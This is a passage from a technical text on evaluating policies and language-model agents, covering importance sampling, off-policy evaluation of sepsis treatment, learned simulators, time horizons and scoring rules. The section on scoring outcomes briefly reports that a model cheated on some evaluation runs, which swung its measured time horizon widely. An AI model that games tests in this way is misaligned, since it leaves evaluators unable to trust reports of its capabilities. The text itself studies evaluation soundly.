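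Because the transitions are unchanged, their probabilities cancel, and the weight is b(s₁)/b′(s₁) however long the run is. According to the textbook, biasing the transitions as well would produce even more collisions. Doing so would also multiply the weight by another factor at every step.

Suppose the proposal raises the probability of an upward acceleration from 0.25 to 0.3 and lowers that of a downward one to 0.2. The average squared weight, which indicates how unevenly the runs are weighted, is 1.02 after one step and 2.3 after 40. If the proposal instead uses probabilities of 0.5 for upward, 0.375 for no and 0.125 for downward acceleration, the average is 1.29 after one step but about 28,000 after 40. A strong bias can still work if the failing runs all have similar weights, but a bias that ignores the current state rarely achieves this.

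### Using the failure probability of each state

*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) presents a method for approximating the ideal way to bias the transitions. Let v(s) be the probability that the tested policy eventually fails from state s, so that v(s) is 1 if s is a failure state. Dynamic programming can calculate v(s), as it did for the maps of collision risk.

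Let p(x | s) be the true probability of a disturbance x, such as another driver braking, and let s′ be the state it leads to. The proposal chooses x with probability

p(x | s) v(s′) / v(s)

For example, suppose a disturbance with a probability of 1 per cent leads to a state with a failure probability of 0.5, and the failure probability is otherwise 0.001. Then v(s) is about 0.006, and the proposal gives the rare disturbance a probability of 83 per cent.

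Each step multiplies the weight by v(s)/v(s′). Over a whole run, everything cancels except the first and last values of v, so every run that ends in failure has the same weight, v(s₁), and the weights don't become more uneven as runs get longer. But v(s₁) is the number the evaluator is trying to estimate. In practice, the evaluator has to approximate v, and errors in the approximation make the weights uneven again.

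Corso and colleagues tested a simulated car making a left turn onto a busy road. Dynamic programming on a coarse grid was feasible with one other vehicle but not with four, so they solved the problem for each of the four vehicles separately and trained a neural network to combine the solutions.

| Share of runs that ended in a collision | One other vehicle | Four other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 0.008 | 0.0011 |
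| All disturbances equally likely | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Estimated failure probabilities | 0.167 | 0.222 |

Making all disturbances equally likely also produced more collisions, but through much less probable sequences of events. The guided method found plausible sequences, such as one in which a driver signals a turn but continues straight, and the tested car pulls out too early.

As with adaptive stress testing, the higher rates don't measure how often the car would really crash, and Corso and colleagues left an accurate estimate of that probability to future work. In the larger problem, they also let only one other vehicle deviate at a time, which rules out collisions that require two drivers to act unusually at once.

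### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting leaves all probabilities unchanged and instead copies the runs that come closest to failure. In the aircraft problem, a natural measure of closeness is the projected miss distance, which is how far apart the aircraft would pass if their vertical rates stayed the same. The method then works as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses a series of thresholds, such as projected misses of 150, 120, 90 and 70 m, with an actual collision as the last level.
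2. The evaluator starts 1,000 ordinary runs, stops each one when it crosses the first threshold, and saves its complete state. If 100 runs cross, the estimated probability of reaching the first level is 0.1.
3. The evaluator starts 1,000 new runs from randomly chosen saved states, with fresh random accelerations, and records what share of them reach the second threshold.
4. The evaluator repeats this for each remaining level and multiplies the five shares together.

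If every share is 0.1, the estimated collision probability is 0.00001, and the estimate takes 5,000 partial runs. In the ideal case, where a run's chance of reaching the next level doesn't depend on which saved state it starts from, the relative error is about 21 per cent. Direct sampling would need about 2.2 million runs to get the same relative error.

Each run takes more compute at a longer horizon, but there are no weights to multiply. The number of levels depends mainly on how rare the failure is. The method needs a simulator that can save and restore its state, or replay the same random events up to a chosen point. It also needs enough randomness after that point for the copies to behave differently.

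The choice of thresholds also matters. If a pilot's sudden manoeuvre turns a projected miss of 200 m into a collision, the run crosses all the thresholds at once, so copying runs that drifted gradually closer doesn't help find such collisions.

### Logged data

Off-policy evaluation uses importance sampling in a different way. A logging policy μ, such as the usual practice of a hospital's doctors, has already produced the trajectories, and the evaluator wants to know how another policy π would have performed. The weight is again the trajectory's probability under π divided by its probability under μ. The starting states and the transitions have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel:

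w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

The evaluator needs to know only how likely each policy was to choose the recorded actions, not how patients respond to treatment. The logging policy must have some chance of taking any action that the tested policy might take.

Long horizons are difficult because a trajectory's weight is a product with one factor for each decision. Suppose the logging policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the tested policy chooses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.8 or 0.2. The average weight is always 1, but the average squared weight grows exponentially, by a factor of (1.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 1.64 per step. Dividing the number of logged trajectories by the average squared weight gives a rough effective sample size, which is the number of direct runs of the tested policy that would be about as informative.

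| Steps | Average squared weight | Effective size of 10,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 6,100 |
| 10 | 141 | 71 |
| 20 | 19,800 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 5.5 × 10^10 | 0.0000002 |

The tested policy would choose its preferred action about 45 times in 50. Under the logging policy, only about two trajectories in a billion include that many preferred actions or more, so 10,000 records almost certainly contain none. The typical weight after 50 steps is about 0.6^50, or eight trillionths. So if rewards can't be negative, the estimate is nearly always far too low, even though it would be right on average over an enormous number of data sets.

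In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2020) prove that, under mild conditions, a trajectory's importance weight shrinks exponentially towards zero as the horizon grows, while the variance of the estimate grows exponentially.

A common remedy is weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. This keeps the estimate within the range of the observed scores but introduces some bias. If a single trajectory has nearly all the weight, though, the estimate depends almost entirely on that trajectory's score.

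### Estimators for longer horizons

Per-decision importance sampling gives the reward at step t a weight that covers only the first t decisions, because later actions can't affect earlier rewards. In the two-action example, the average squared weight of a reward at step 5 is 11.9, even if the trajectory continues to step 50. The method doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end, such as whether a patient survived. With rewards throughout, discounting has to be strong enough to offset the growth of the weights, which in the two-action example means a discount factor below about 0.78.

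State-distribution estimators avoid the product altogether. They weight the reward at step t by

dₜ^π(s, a) / dₜ^μ(s, a)

where dₜ is the probability that a policy is in state s and takes action a at that step. If earlier actions have no effect on the state at step 50, the weight of that step's reward is simply 1.8 or 0.2, and its average square is 1.64, as at step 1. Liu and colleagues show that if these ratios stay bounded, the variance grows no faster than the square of the horizon. Since the total reward can grow in proportion to the horizon, the relative error need not get worse at all.

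The evaluator has to estimate the ratios because nobody has observed how often the tested policy visits each state. Errors in these estimates can bias the result.

Doubly robust estimators combine the weights with a model that predicts the score. Write Q̂(s, a) for the predicted score after taking action a in state s, and V̂(s) for the prediction averaged over the tested policy's actions. Working backwards from the end of each logged trajectory, the estimate is

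Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + [π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)] (rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

The last bracket is the difference between the recorded result and the model's prediction. If the model is accurate, these corrections are small or average out. If the model is wrong but the action probabilities are right, the corrections remove the model's bias on average. The estimate is therefore right on average if either component is right, which explains the name. But the ratios still multiply from step to step, so large prediction errors produce high variance over a long horizon.

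These refinements don't always reduce the variance. Suppose every trajectory earns 1 at the first step and loses 1 at the second, for a total of 0. Plain importance sampling multiplies this total by the weight, so its estimate is always correct. Per-decision importance sampling weights the two rewards differently, so they no longer cancel. If the factors are 1.8 at the first step and 0.2 at the second, the estimate is 1.8 − (1.8 × 0.2) = 1.44. If the first action doesn't affect the second state, the variance per trajectory is 0 for plain importance sampling, 1.05 for the per-decision version and 1.28 for the state-distribution version.

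Liu and colleagues found the same ordering in one of three two-step examples, with variances of 0.23, 0.27 and 0.32, even though they gave the last method the exact ratios. The order was different again in the other two. State-distribution weights do better over long horizons, where the product of ratios becomes unmanageable.

Another approach, described by Bossens and Thomas (2022) in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, is to drop the factors for states in which the choice of action makes little difference to the outcome. If only 8 of 50 decisions matter in the two-action example, the average squared weight falls from 55 billion to 52. One of their methods identifies these states by checking whether a learned model predicts nearly the same future reward for every action. Dropping a state where the action does matter can bias the estimate, because the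 evaluator no longer corrects for that action.

Enough logged data can support a decision to adopt a new policy. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sought a lower bound on a new policy's performance rather than a single best estimate. In a digital-marketing test with 100,000 logged trajectories, the old policy had a click rate of 0.00432. The new policy's rate was at least 0.00447 with 95 per cent confidence, so a company could have adopted it without a trial run. Thomas puts the new policy's true rate at about 0.00496.

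### Evaluating sepsis treatment from hospital records

Medicine often has fewer records, longer sequences of decisions and less freedom to experiment. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) examined these problems using records from 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, a learned policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward came only at the end and was 100 for survival or −100 for death.

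The learned policy was deterministic, so a patient's weight was zero unless the doctors had made the recommended choice every time. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Their stays lasted an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. The evaluation therefore depended on a few unusually short stays and provided almost no evidence about long treatment.

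Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients, whose stays averaged 6 intervals. Doctors vary their choices, so their decisions over a long stay are unlikely to all match any fixed rule.

The estimates were therefore unreliable, and some unweighted ones were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. With weighted per-decision importance sampling, the policy of never giving either treatment appeared to be the best, but the only patients who matched it were those whose doctors had given neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with. With a weighted doubly robust estimator, the learned policy appeared to be better than the doctors, but the estimator's optimistic model inflated the estimate, and the apparent advantage disappeared without the model.

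Other researchers had used a simpler check, plotting mortality against the difference between the dose given and the dose a policy recommended, but it was no better. Mortality was lowest where the two doses agreed, which seemed to favour the policy, but Gottesman and colleagues found similar curves for policies that recommended random treatment or no treatment, mainly because sicker patients receive higher doses.

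Off-policy evaluation also assumes that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the outcome. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in a sepsis simulator in which Oberst and Sontag hid patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the learning program. Importance sampling and a learned model both gave optimistic estimates of the resulting policy's performance, but the policy performed poorly when they ran it in the simulator. More records without these variables would not have corrected the estimates.

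Gottesman and colleagues recommend reporting the effective sample size and examining which patients have high weights. They also suggest evaluating policies that stay close to current practice, or that allow several treatments in each state, because this keeps more of the records useful. For a long treatment, this may mean testing a small change to existing practice instead of an entirely new policy.

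### The simulation lemma

The model-based estimates in the sepsis study came from a learned simulator, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. A learned simulator can run any policy for any number of steps without importance weights. Its estimates were the most stable there, but they were far too optimistic. The doctors' policy was worth about 30 on the study's discounted scale. The simulator's estimate for the learned policy was about 70, even though a policy under which every patient survived would be worth only about 50.

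The simulation lemma limits how wrong such an estimate can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the simulator's reward predictions are wrong by at most ε_R, and its next-state probabilities are wrong by at most ε_T. The second error is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the true and predicted probabilities of any set of next states. For a fixed policy over H steps without discounting, the estimated value differs from the true one by at most

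Hε_R + ε_T H(H − 1)/2

The proof compares the two value functions one step at a time. Reward error adds at most ε_R to their difference at each step. A wrong transition can send the run to a state with a different future. If k steps remain to be scored after the transition, the rewards from that future total at most k, so the transition error adds at most kε_T. Summing kε_T over k from 0 to H − 1 gives the second term.

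Suppose the rewards are exact and ε_T is 0.001. The possible error is 0.045 after 10 steps and about 5 after 100, which is 5 per cent of the largest possible total. After 1,000 steps it is about 500, or half the largest possible total. As with the bound for policy errors, the quadratic growth comes from early mistakes that affect everything after them. With discounting, the bound levels off at

ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(1 − γ)²

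For the probability of failing at some point during the run, the error is at most Hε_T, since the score can change by no more than 1. This bound is still too large for rare failures. With ε_T = 0.001 and 40 steps, the simulated collision probability could be wrong by up to 0.04, more than 100 times the 0.0003 estimated in the aircraft test.

Actual errors can be much smaller than these bounds, because they may cancel out or fade as the system settles. But ε_T has to be small in the states that the tested policy reaches. A simulator trained on recordings of skilled operators may predict the effects of their actions well but be inaccurate when a poor policy drops an object or pushes it off the table.

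### Testing robots in a video model

For a robot that acts on camera images, the simulator has to predict what the cameras will record. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot data to do this. The model receives the current images and a sequence of planned robot positions, and generates matching views from four cameras. The policy then chooses its next movements from the generated images, which makes the evaluation closed-loop.

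The team compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated run lasted 8 seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The study used more than 1,600 trials on real robots, including tests in altered scenes.

The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. But the predicted rates were consistently too low. A developer could therefore use the simulator to choose between versions but not to find out how often the chosen one would succeed.

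The team measured ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this metric considers the other policies that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest real difference in success rate. It then averages these values over all policies. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 70, 60 and 30 per cent, and the simulator predicts 40, 45 and 10. It has reversed the first two, whose real rates differ by 10 points, so the score is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.07. A perfect ranking scores zero, and mistakes between policies with similar real success rates add little to the score.

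The team also used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects or change the background, and recreated these scenes with the real robot. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would do the least harm and a new object to pick up the most, with a new background in between. The rank violation was 0.06 and the correlation 0.86, although these figures are based on only a few conditions. For tasks with a new object, all the policies did so poorly that they were hard to tell apart.

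The videos also showed why some runs failed. When told to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a familiar banana instead. In other edited scenes, the team found potentially unsafe behaviour and then reproduced it on the real robot.

These results are encouraging for short tasks, but they don't show that the rankings would hold for a task that takes several minutes. The policy would have to act on many more generated images, and small errors in an object's position could accumulate. With 80 real trials per policy, a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, so the study provides little evidence for ranking policies that differ by only a few points.

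An evaluator who needs a real-world success rate can correct the simulator's estimate with some real trials, much as a doubly robust estimator corrects its model. Suppose a policy succeeds in 40 per cent of 1,000 simulated scenes. The evaluator then runs it in 80 other scenes, both in simulation and in the real world, and it succeeds in 42 per cent of the simulated trials and 60 per cent of the real ones. Adding the 18-point difference to the original 40 per cent gives an estimated real-world success rate of 58 per cent.

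How much this helps depends on whether the simulator predicts the outcomes of individual scenes correctly, and it can rank policies well without doing so. If its only mistakes in the 80 scenes were scoring some real successes as failures, the standard error would be about 4.6 points, compared with 5.5 for the 80 real trials alone. The correction also applies only to the run length at which the evaluator measured it. A 60-second task needs its own real trials, because the simulator's error may be much larger after 60 seconds than after 8.

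## Long tasks done by language-model agents

A language-model agent works through a task by alternating between writing and using tools. The program that runs the agent, called a scaffold, sends the model an instruction and a list of tools, such as a web search, a file editor or a command line. The model replies with a message, which may include a tool call. The scaffold carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the updated conversation to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the scaffold stops it. The trajectory is the record of all the messages, tool calls and results.

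The policy is the model together with its scaffold. It acts on the history, because the model reads the earlier conversation before writing each message. When the conversation grows too long for the model to read, the scaffold has to drop or summarise part of it. Changing the rule for doing this changes the policy, even if the model stays the same.

### Limits on actions, tokens and money

Every evaluation has to stop the agent after a set number of actions, tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), hours or dollars. This limit is effectively the evaluation horizon, because an unfinished task normally counts as a failure. The choice of unit matters because an agent that writes two pages of reasoning before each action may run out of tokens sooner than one that acts immediately, even if it needs fewer actions.

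Changing the limit on actions can change which agent looks better. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, trained several versions of a small language model on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product matching a description. Within 5 actions, one version completed 27.7 per cent of its tasks and another completed 45.4 per cent. Within 15 actions, the first completed 68.3 per cent and the second 66.6 per cent. The gap at 5 actions is far larger than the variation between repeated tests, but the gap at 15 could easily be chance.

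Setting an agent's limit in dollars lets it be compared with a person. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, but the person is cheaper above it. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each 1 per cent improvement had taken about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500.

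Six models then worked on an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, so the exact horizons are unreliable. But the pattern matches METR's earlier tests, in which agents did well on cheap, simple tasks and fell behind people as budgets grew. An agent could therefore beat a person in a comparison at $1,000 but lose at $10,000.

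### Step accuracy and horizon length

An agent that has enough budget can still fail by making a mistake along the way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the simplest case, in which every step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake fails the task. The probability of completing t steps is then pᵗ. The horizon length is the number of steps at which this probability falls to a chosen level s:

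H_s = ln s / ln p

Rounded up to whole steps, this gives:

| Step accuracy | Horizon length, s = 0.5 | Horizon length, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 3 |
| 99% | 69 | 23 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 224 |
| 99.99% | 6,932 | 2,232 |

Dividing the error rate per step by ten makes the horizon about ten times as long. In a test of single steps, an improvement in accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent would look tiny. Progress can therefore seem to be slowing on such a test while the length of task a model can finish is growing fast.

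To see whether real models behave this way, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that is easy in every respect except its length. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the word's number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning, and all the necessary information is in the conversation.

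Five of the seven models in the main test got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake, so its accuracy must have fallen as the runs went on.

The fall in accuracy has two likely causes: the conversation gets longer, and it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate them, the experimenters replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

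Even with a flawless history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the first turn because of the task's length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because language models learn to predict the likeliest continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a flawless history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors. Self-conditioning is a form of compounding error, like that of an imitator whose first mistake leads to unfamiliar states.

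Models trained to reason before they answer did not have this problem. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models remained as accurate at turn 100 even when every answer in the history was wrong, possibly because they worked on each new turn without referring back to their earlier answers. Showing only the most recent turns helped models without reasoning, but this is possible only when the older turns don't matter. Telling models to recheck their previous total had mixed results, partly because the checks used up space in the conversation and introduced new errors.

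Reasoning also lets a model do more in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and required the right sum at least 80 per cent of the time. Large models that answered directly could handle no more than six words, while with reasoning GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If accuracy was constant, these two figures correspond to about 99.99 and 99.95 per cent per step, a difference that an ordinary test would hardly detect. Both models date from 2025, but newer ones also depend on reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that GPT-5.5, without writing out any reasoning, succeeds half the time on questions that take people about three minutes.

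It is harder to tell how often self-conditioning affects agents on realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20 to 48 per cent of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct in such tasks is subjective. Their main experiment also gives no credit for correcting a mistake, whereas a programming agent can often run a test, see that it fails and fix the code.

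### How METR calculates a time horizon

Most tasks don't divide into equal steps, which is why METR's time horizon uses human working time instead. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the human time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures, which means that the odds of success on a task of length t are

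(h₅₀ / t)^β

The odds of success are even at t = h₅₀, so h₅₀ is the 50 per cent time horizon. The exponent β measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are 4 to 1.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of the task length at which each model succeeds half the time: about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails to make this estimate, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

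The newest values come from the update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about one working week of human work and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The update added much longer tasks and also more open-ended ones, on which the models did worse. One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

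An agent with a time horizon of a week can't necessarily replace a week of ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR's original tasks can all be scored automatically, involve no other agents and rarely penalize mistakes. He also objects that the human completion times come from a small and unrepresentative group.

Results on actual work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues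 that the 80 per cent horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. The two data sets contain different tasks, so both findings can be accurate, but OpenAI's figures are the better guide to work similar to its own.

### Testing the constant-hazard model

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of these results, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. This is the constant hazard described earlier, and Sinha and colleagues' formula is the same model with steps instead of minutes. The success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h₅₀), where h₅₀ is the 50 per cent horizon, so h₅₀ is like a radioactive half-life. Because the model has only one adjustable number, the 50 per cent horizon also determines the 80 per cent horizon, which should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about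 0.32, times as long.

Claude Opus 4.5 does not fit this prediction. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. The ratio is 0.09, whereas a constant hazard would put the 80 per cent horizon at 93 minutes. The two reported horizons also determine METR's logistic curve (β is about 0.58), which makes a wider comparison possible:

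| Length of task in human time | Success on the logistic curve | Success with constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 93 minutes | 66% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 30% | 6% |

Compared with the constant-hazard model, the agent fails more of the short tasks and completes more of the long ones.

Part of the misfit could be measurement error. The upper limit of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours, and METR put this down to limited data. If the true 50 per cent horizon were only 84 minutes, a 27-minute horizon at 80 per cent would fit the model exactly. However, METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes, an even lower ratio of 0.07. (The two models attempted largely the same tasks, so this is not independent confirmation.)

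Choosing a logistic curve can't explain the misfit either, because a logistic curve with the same slope as the constant-hazard curve at the 50 per cent point would have a ratio of about 0.37.

OpenAI's data deviate from the constant-hazard model in the same direction. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. In October the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was 46 per cent, which implies about 21 per cent on tasks twice as long, but the actual rate was 35 per cent. In March the predicted rate was 5 per cent and the actual rate was 13 per cent. This is only a rough check, because each group covers a range of lengths and may contain different kinds of work.

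The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but 30 per cent of tasks are difficult, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and the other 70 per cent are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. The overall success rate is then 80 per cent at 27 minutes and 50 per cent at 4 hours 49 minutes, which matches both horizons for Opus 4.5. Most failures on short tasks come from the difficult group, and nearly all successes on long tasks come from the easy group. The same effect appeared in the example of runs in rain and dry weather, where the overall hazard fell although no single run became safer.

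Alternatively, the hazard may really fall during a task. An agent might misunderstand the instructions at the start but work reliably once it has understood them, or it might correct many of its later mistakes. Self-conditioning, in which mistakes make further mistakes more likely, would instead make the hazard rise during a task and put the ratio above 0.32. It may still happen in some runs, but it can't explain the low ratio.

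An evaluator can't distinguish between these explanations from the two horizons alone. They would also need to record when failures happen within each run, and run the same tasks many times to see whether the same ones keep failing.

The choice between the constant-hazard model and the logistic curve matters most when high reliability is needed. For Opus 4.5, the constant-hazard model gives a 99 per cent horizon of about 4 minutes, while extending the logistic curve gives about 7 seconds. Neither figure is trustworthy so far from the data, so evaluators who need 99 per cent reliability have to test for it directly with many short tasks.

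### Reliability over repeated runs

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent succeeds consistently. Suppose agent A completes the same half of the tasks every time and fails the rest, while agent B has an even chance of completing each task. Both have a success rate of 50 per cent on a single attempt.

| Result on a task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 50% | 50% |
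| At least one of four attempts succeeds | 50% | 94% |
| All four attempts succeed | 50% | 6% |

The probability of at least one success in k attempts is usually written pass@k, and the probability that all k succeed is written pass^k. Agent B is more useful when the user can easily check results, for instance by running tests on a program, because the user can keep the attempt that works. If nobody checks the results, agent A is safer for repeated work, provided that the user knows which tasks it can do.

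To estimate pass^k, an evaluator must run every task several times. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs on a task, the unbiased estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With 6 successes in 8 runs and k = 4, this gives 15/70, or 21 per cent. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives 32 per cent, and this method's estimates are too high on average. The evaluator then averages the unbiased estimates over all tasks. Raising the average success rate across tasks to the power k would be wrong, because it would give agents A and B the same score.

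In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two courses of action and found that swapping the order of the options changed many models' answers. They therefore ask each question in both orders and count it as correct only if both answers are right. Random guessing then scores 25 per cent, and a model that always picks the first option scores zero.

### Scoring outcomes, milestones and paths

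All of these success rates depend on what counts as success. The simplest rule scores only the outcome, such as whether the finished program passes its tests. It lets the agent reach the result in any way, which is an advantage when there are many good ways, but it can reward cheating. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. Counting these runs as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. Excluding them avoids that choice but discards part of the test. Because the range is so wide, the horizon is not very informative until the evaluator has decided which runs are legitimate, which requires reading the trajectories.

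Milestones give partial credit for progress, which helps distinguish between agents that rarely finish. They can also give credit for steps that the agent has to undo. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent acts through text commands, one task is to put a heated mug in a cabinet. In a run that Liu and colleagues describe, the agent put the cold mug in the cabinet, took it out again, heated it and put it back. With one point for heating and one for placement, the agent would have earned half the points if the run had ended after it first put the mug in the cabinet, even though it still had to take the mug out to heat it.

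Partial credit can also change how far apart two agents appear. WebShop scores how well the purchase matches the description, but counts the task as completed only if the match is perfect. Two of the versions that Liu and colleagues trained had average match scores of 82.2 and 77.2, but they completed 68.3 and 67.7 per cent of their tasks. The difference between them is therefore very small for a customer who needs an exact match.

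Path scoring compares the agent's steps with a reference path. *MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 107 medical tasks based on scans, pathology slides and reports. For each task, clinicians checked a reference path of two to four tool calls, such as describing the image, reading the text in it and searching the web. The next table shows how often six models were still on the reference path after each step, and the scores for their final answers from 0 to 100.

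| Model | On the path at step 1 | At step 2 | At step 3 | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.6% | 9.4% | 1.0% | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 0% | 27.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.3% | 1.9% | 0% | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 7.5% | 0.9% | 0% | 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 23.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 31.3 |

The best result at step 3 was only 1.9 per cent, from GPT-4o. A departure from the reference path could be a failure or a valid alternative, and the table gives some reason to suspect the latter. Claude Opus 4.6 never took the first step of the reference path, yet its outcome score was within 0.3 points of the best of the 18 models in the main comparison.

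The reference path isn't always the best one for a model. GPT-5.4 scored 31.5 when it chose its own tools, 49.5 when the benchmark told it which tool to use next, and 60.7 when it answered directly from the image without tools. If the aim is only to get the right answer, it isn't a mistake for GPT-5.4 to skip the reference's tool calls.

Most of the runs nevertheless contained real failures. In 64.2 per cent of them, the agent made errors that would be failures on any path, such as a tool call in the wrong format. In 99.2 per cent, the agent made fewer calls than the reference, and in many it answered before it had gathered the evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 31.3 when it chose its own tools and 66.4 when the benchmark chose them. Clinicians who reviewed 144 of the runs, from four models, gave the reasoning an average of 28.5 out of 100. In medicine the evidence matters even when the answer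 is right, because a doctor has to be able to check how the agent reached it.

Overlap with the reference path can't separate acceptable departures from harmful ones. Only 36 runs matched the reference for at least two steps, and 2.8 per cent of these ended with a correct answer, compared with 10.7 per cent of all runs. Ashraf and colleagues note that the longer matches come from the hardest tasks, so following the path probably didn't cause the failures. A better method is to score the outcome and separately check the few steps that every acceptable path must contain, in order only where the order matters. For example, the temporal logic described earlier can require that an agent read a measurement before reporting it, without prescribing the rest of the path.

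### Judging single actions with and without hindsight

An evaluator may still want to know which actions in a long run helped. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues used ALFWorld to test how well six models that answer questions with a choice or a score could judge this. The models saw either the run up to the action in question (the "prefix") or the whole run without being told whether the task had succeeded ("hindsight"). They were asked either whether the task would succeed after the action or whether the action had helped to achieve the goal.

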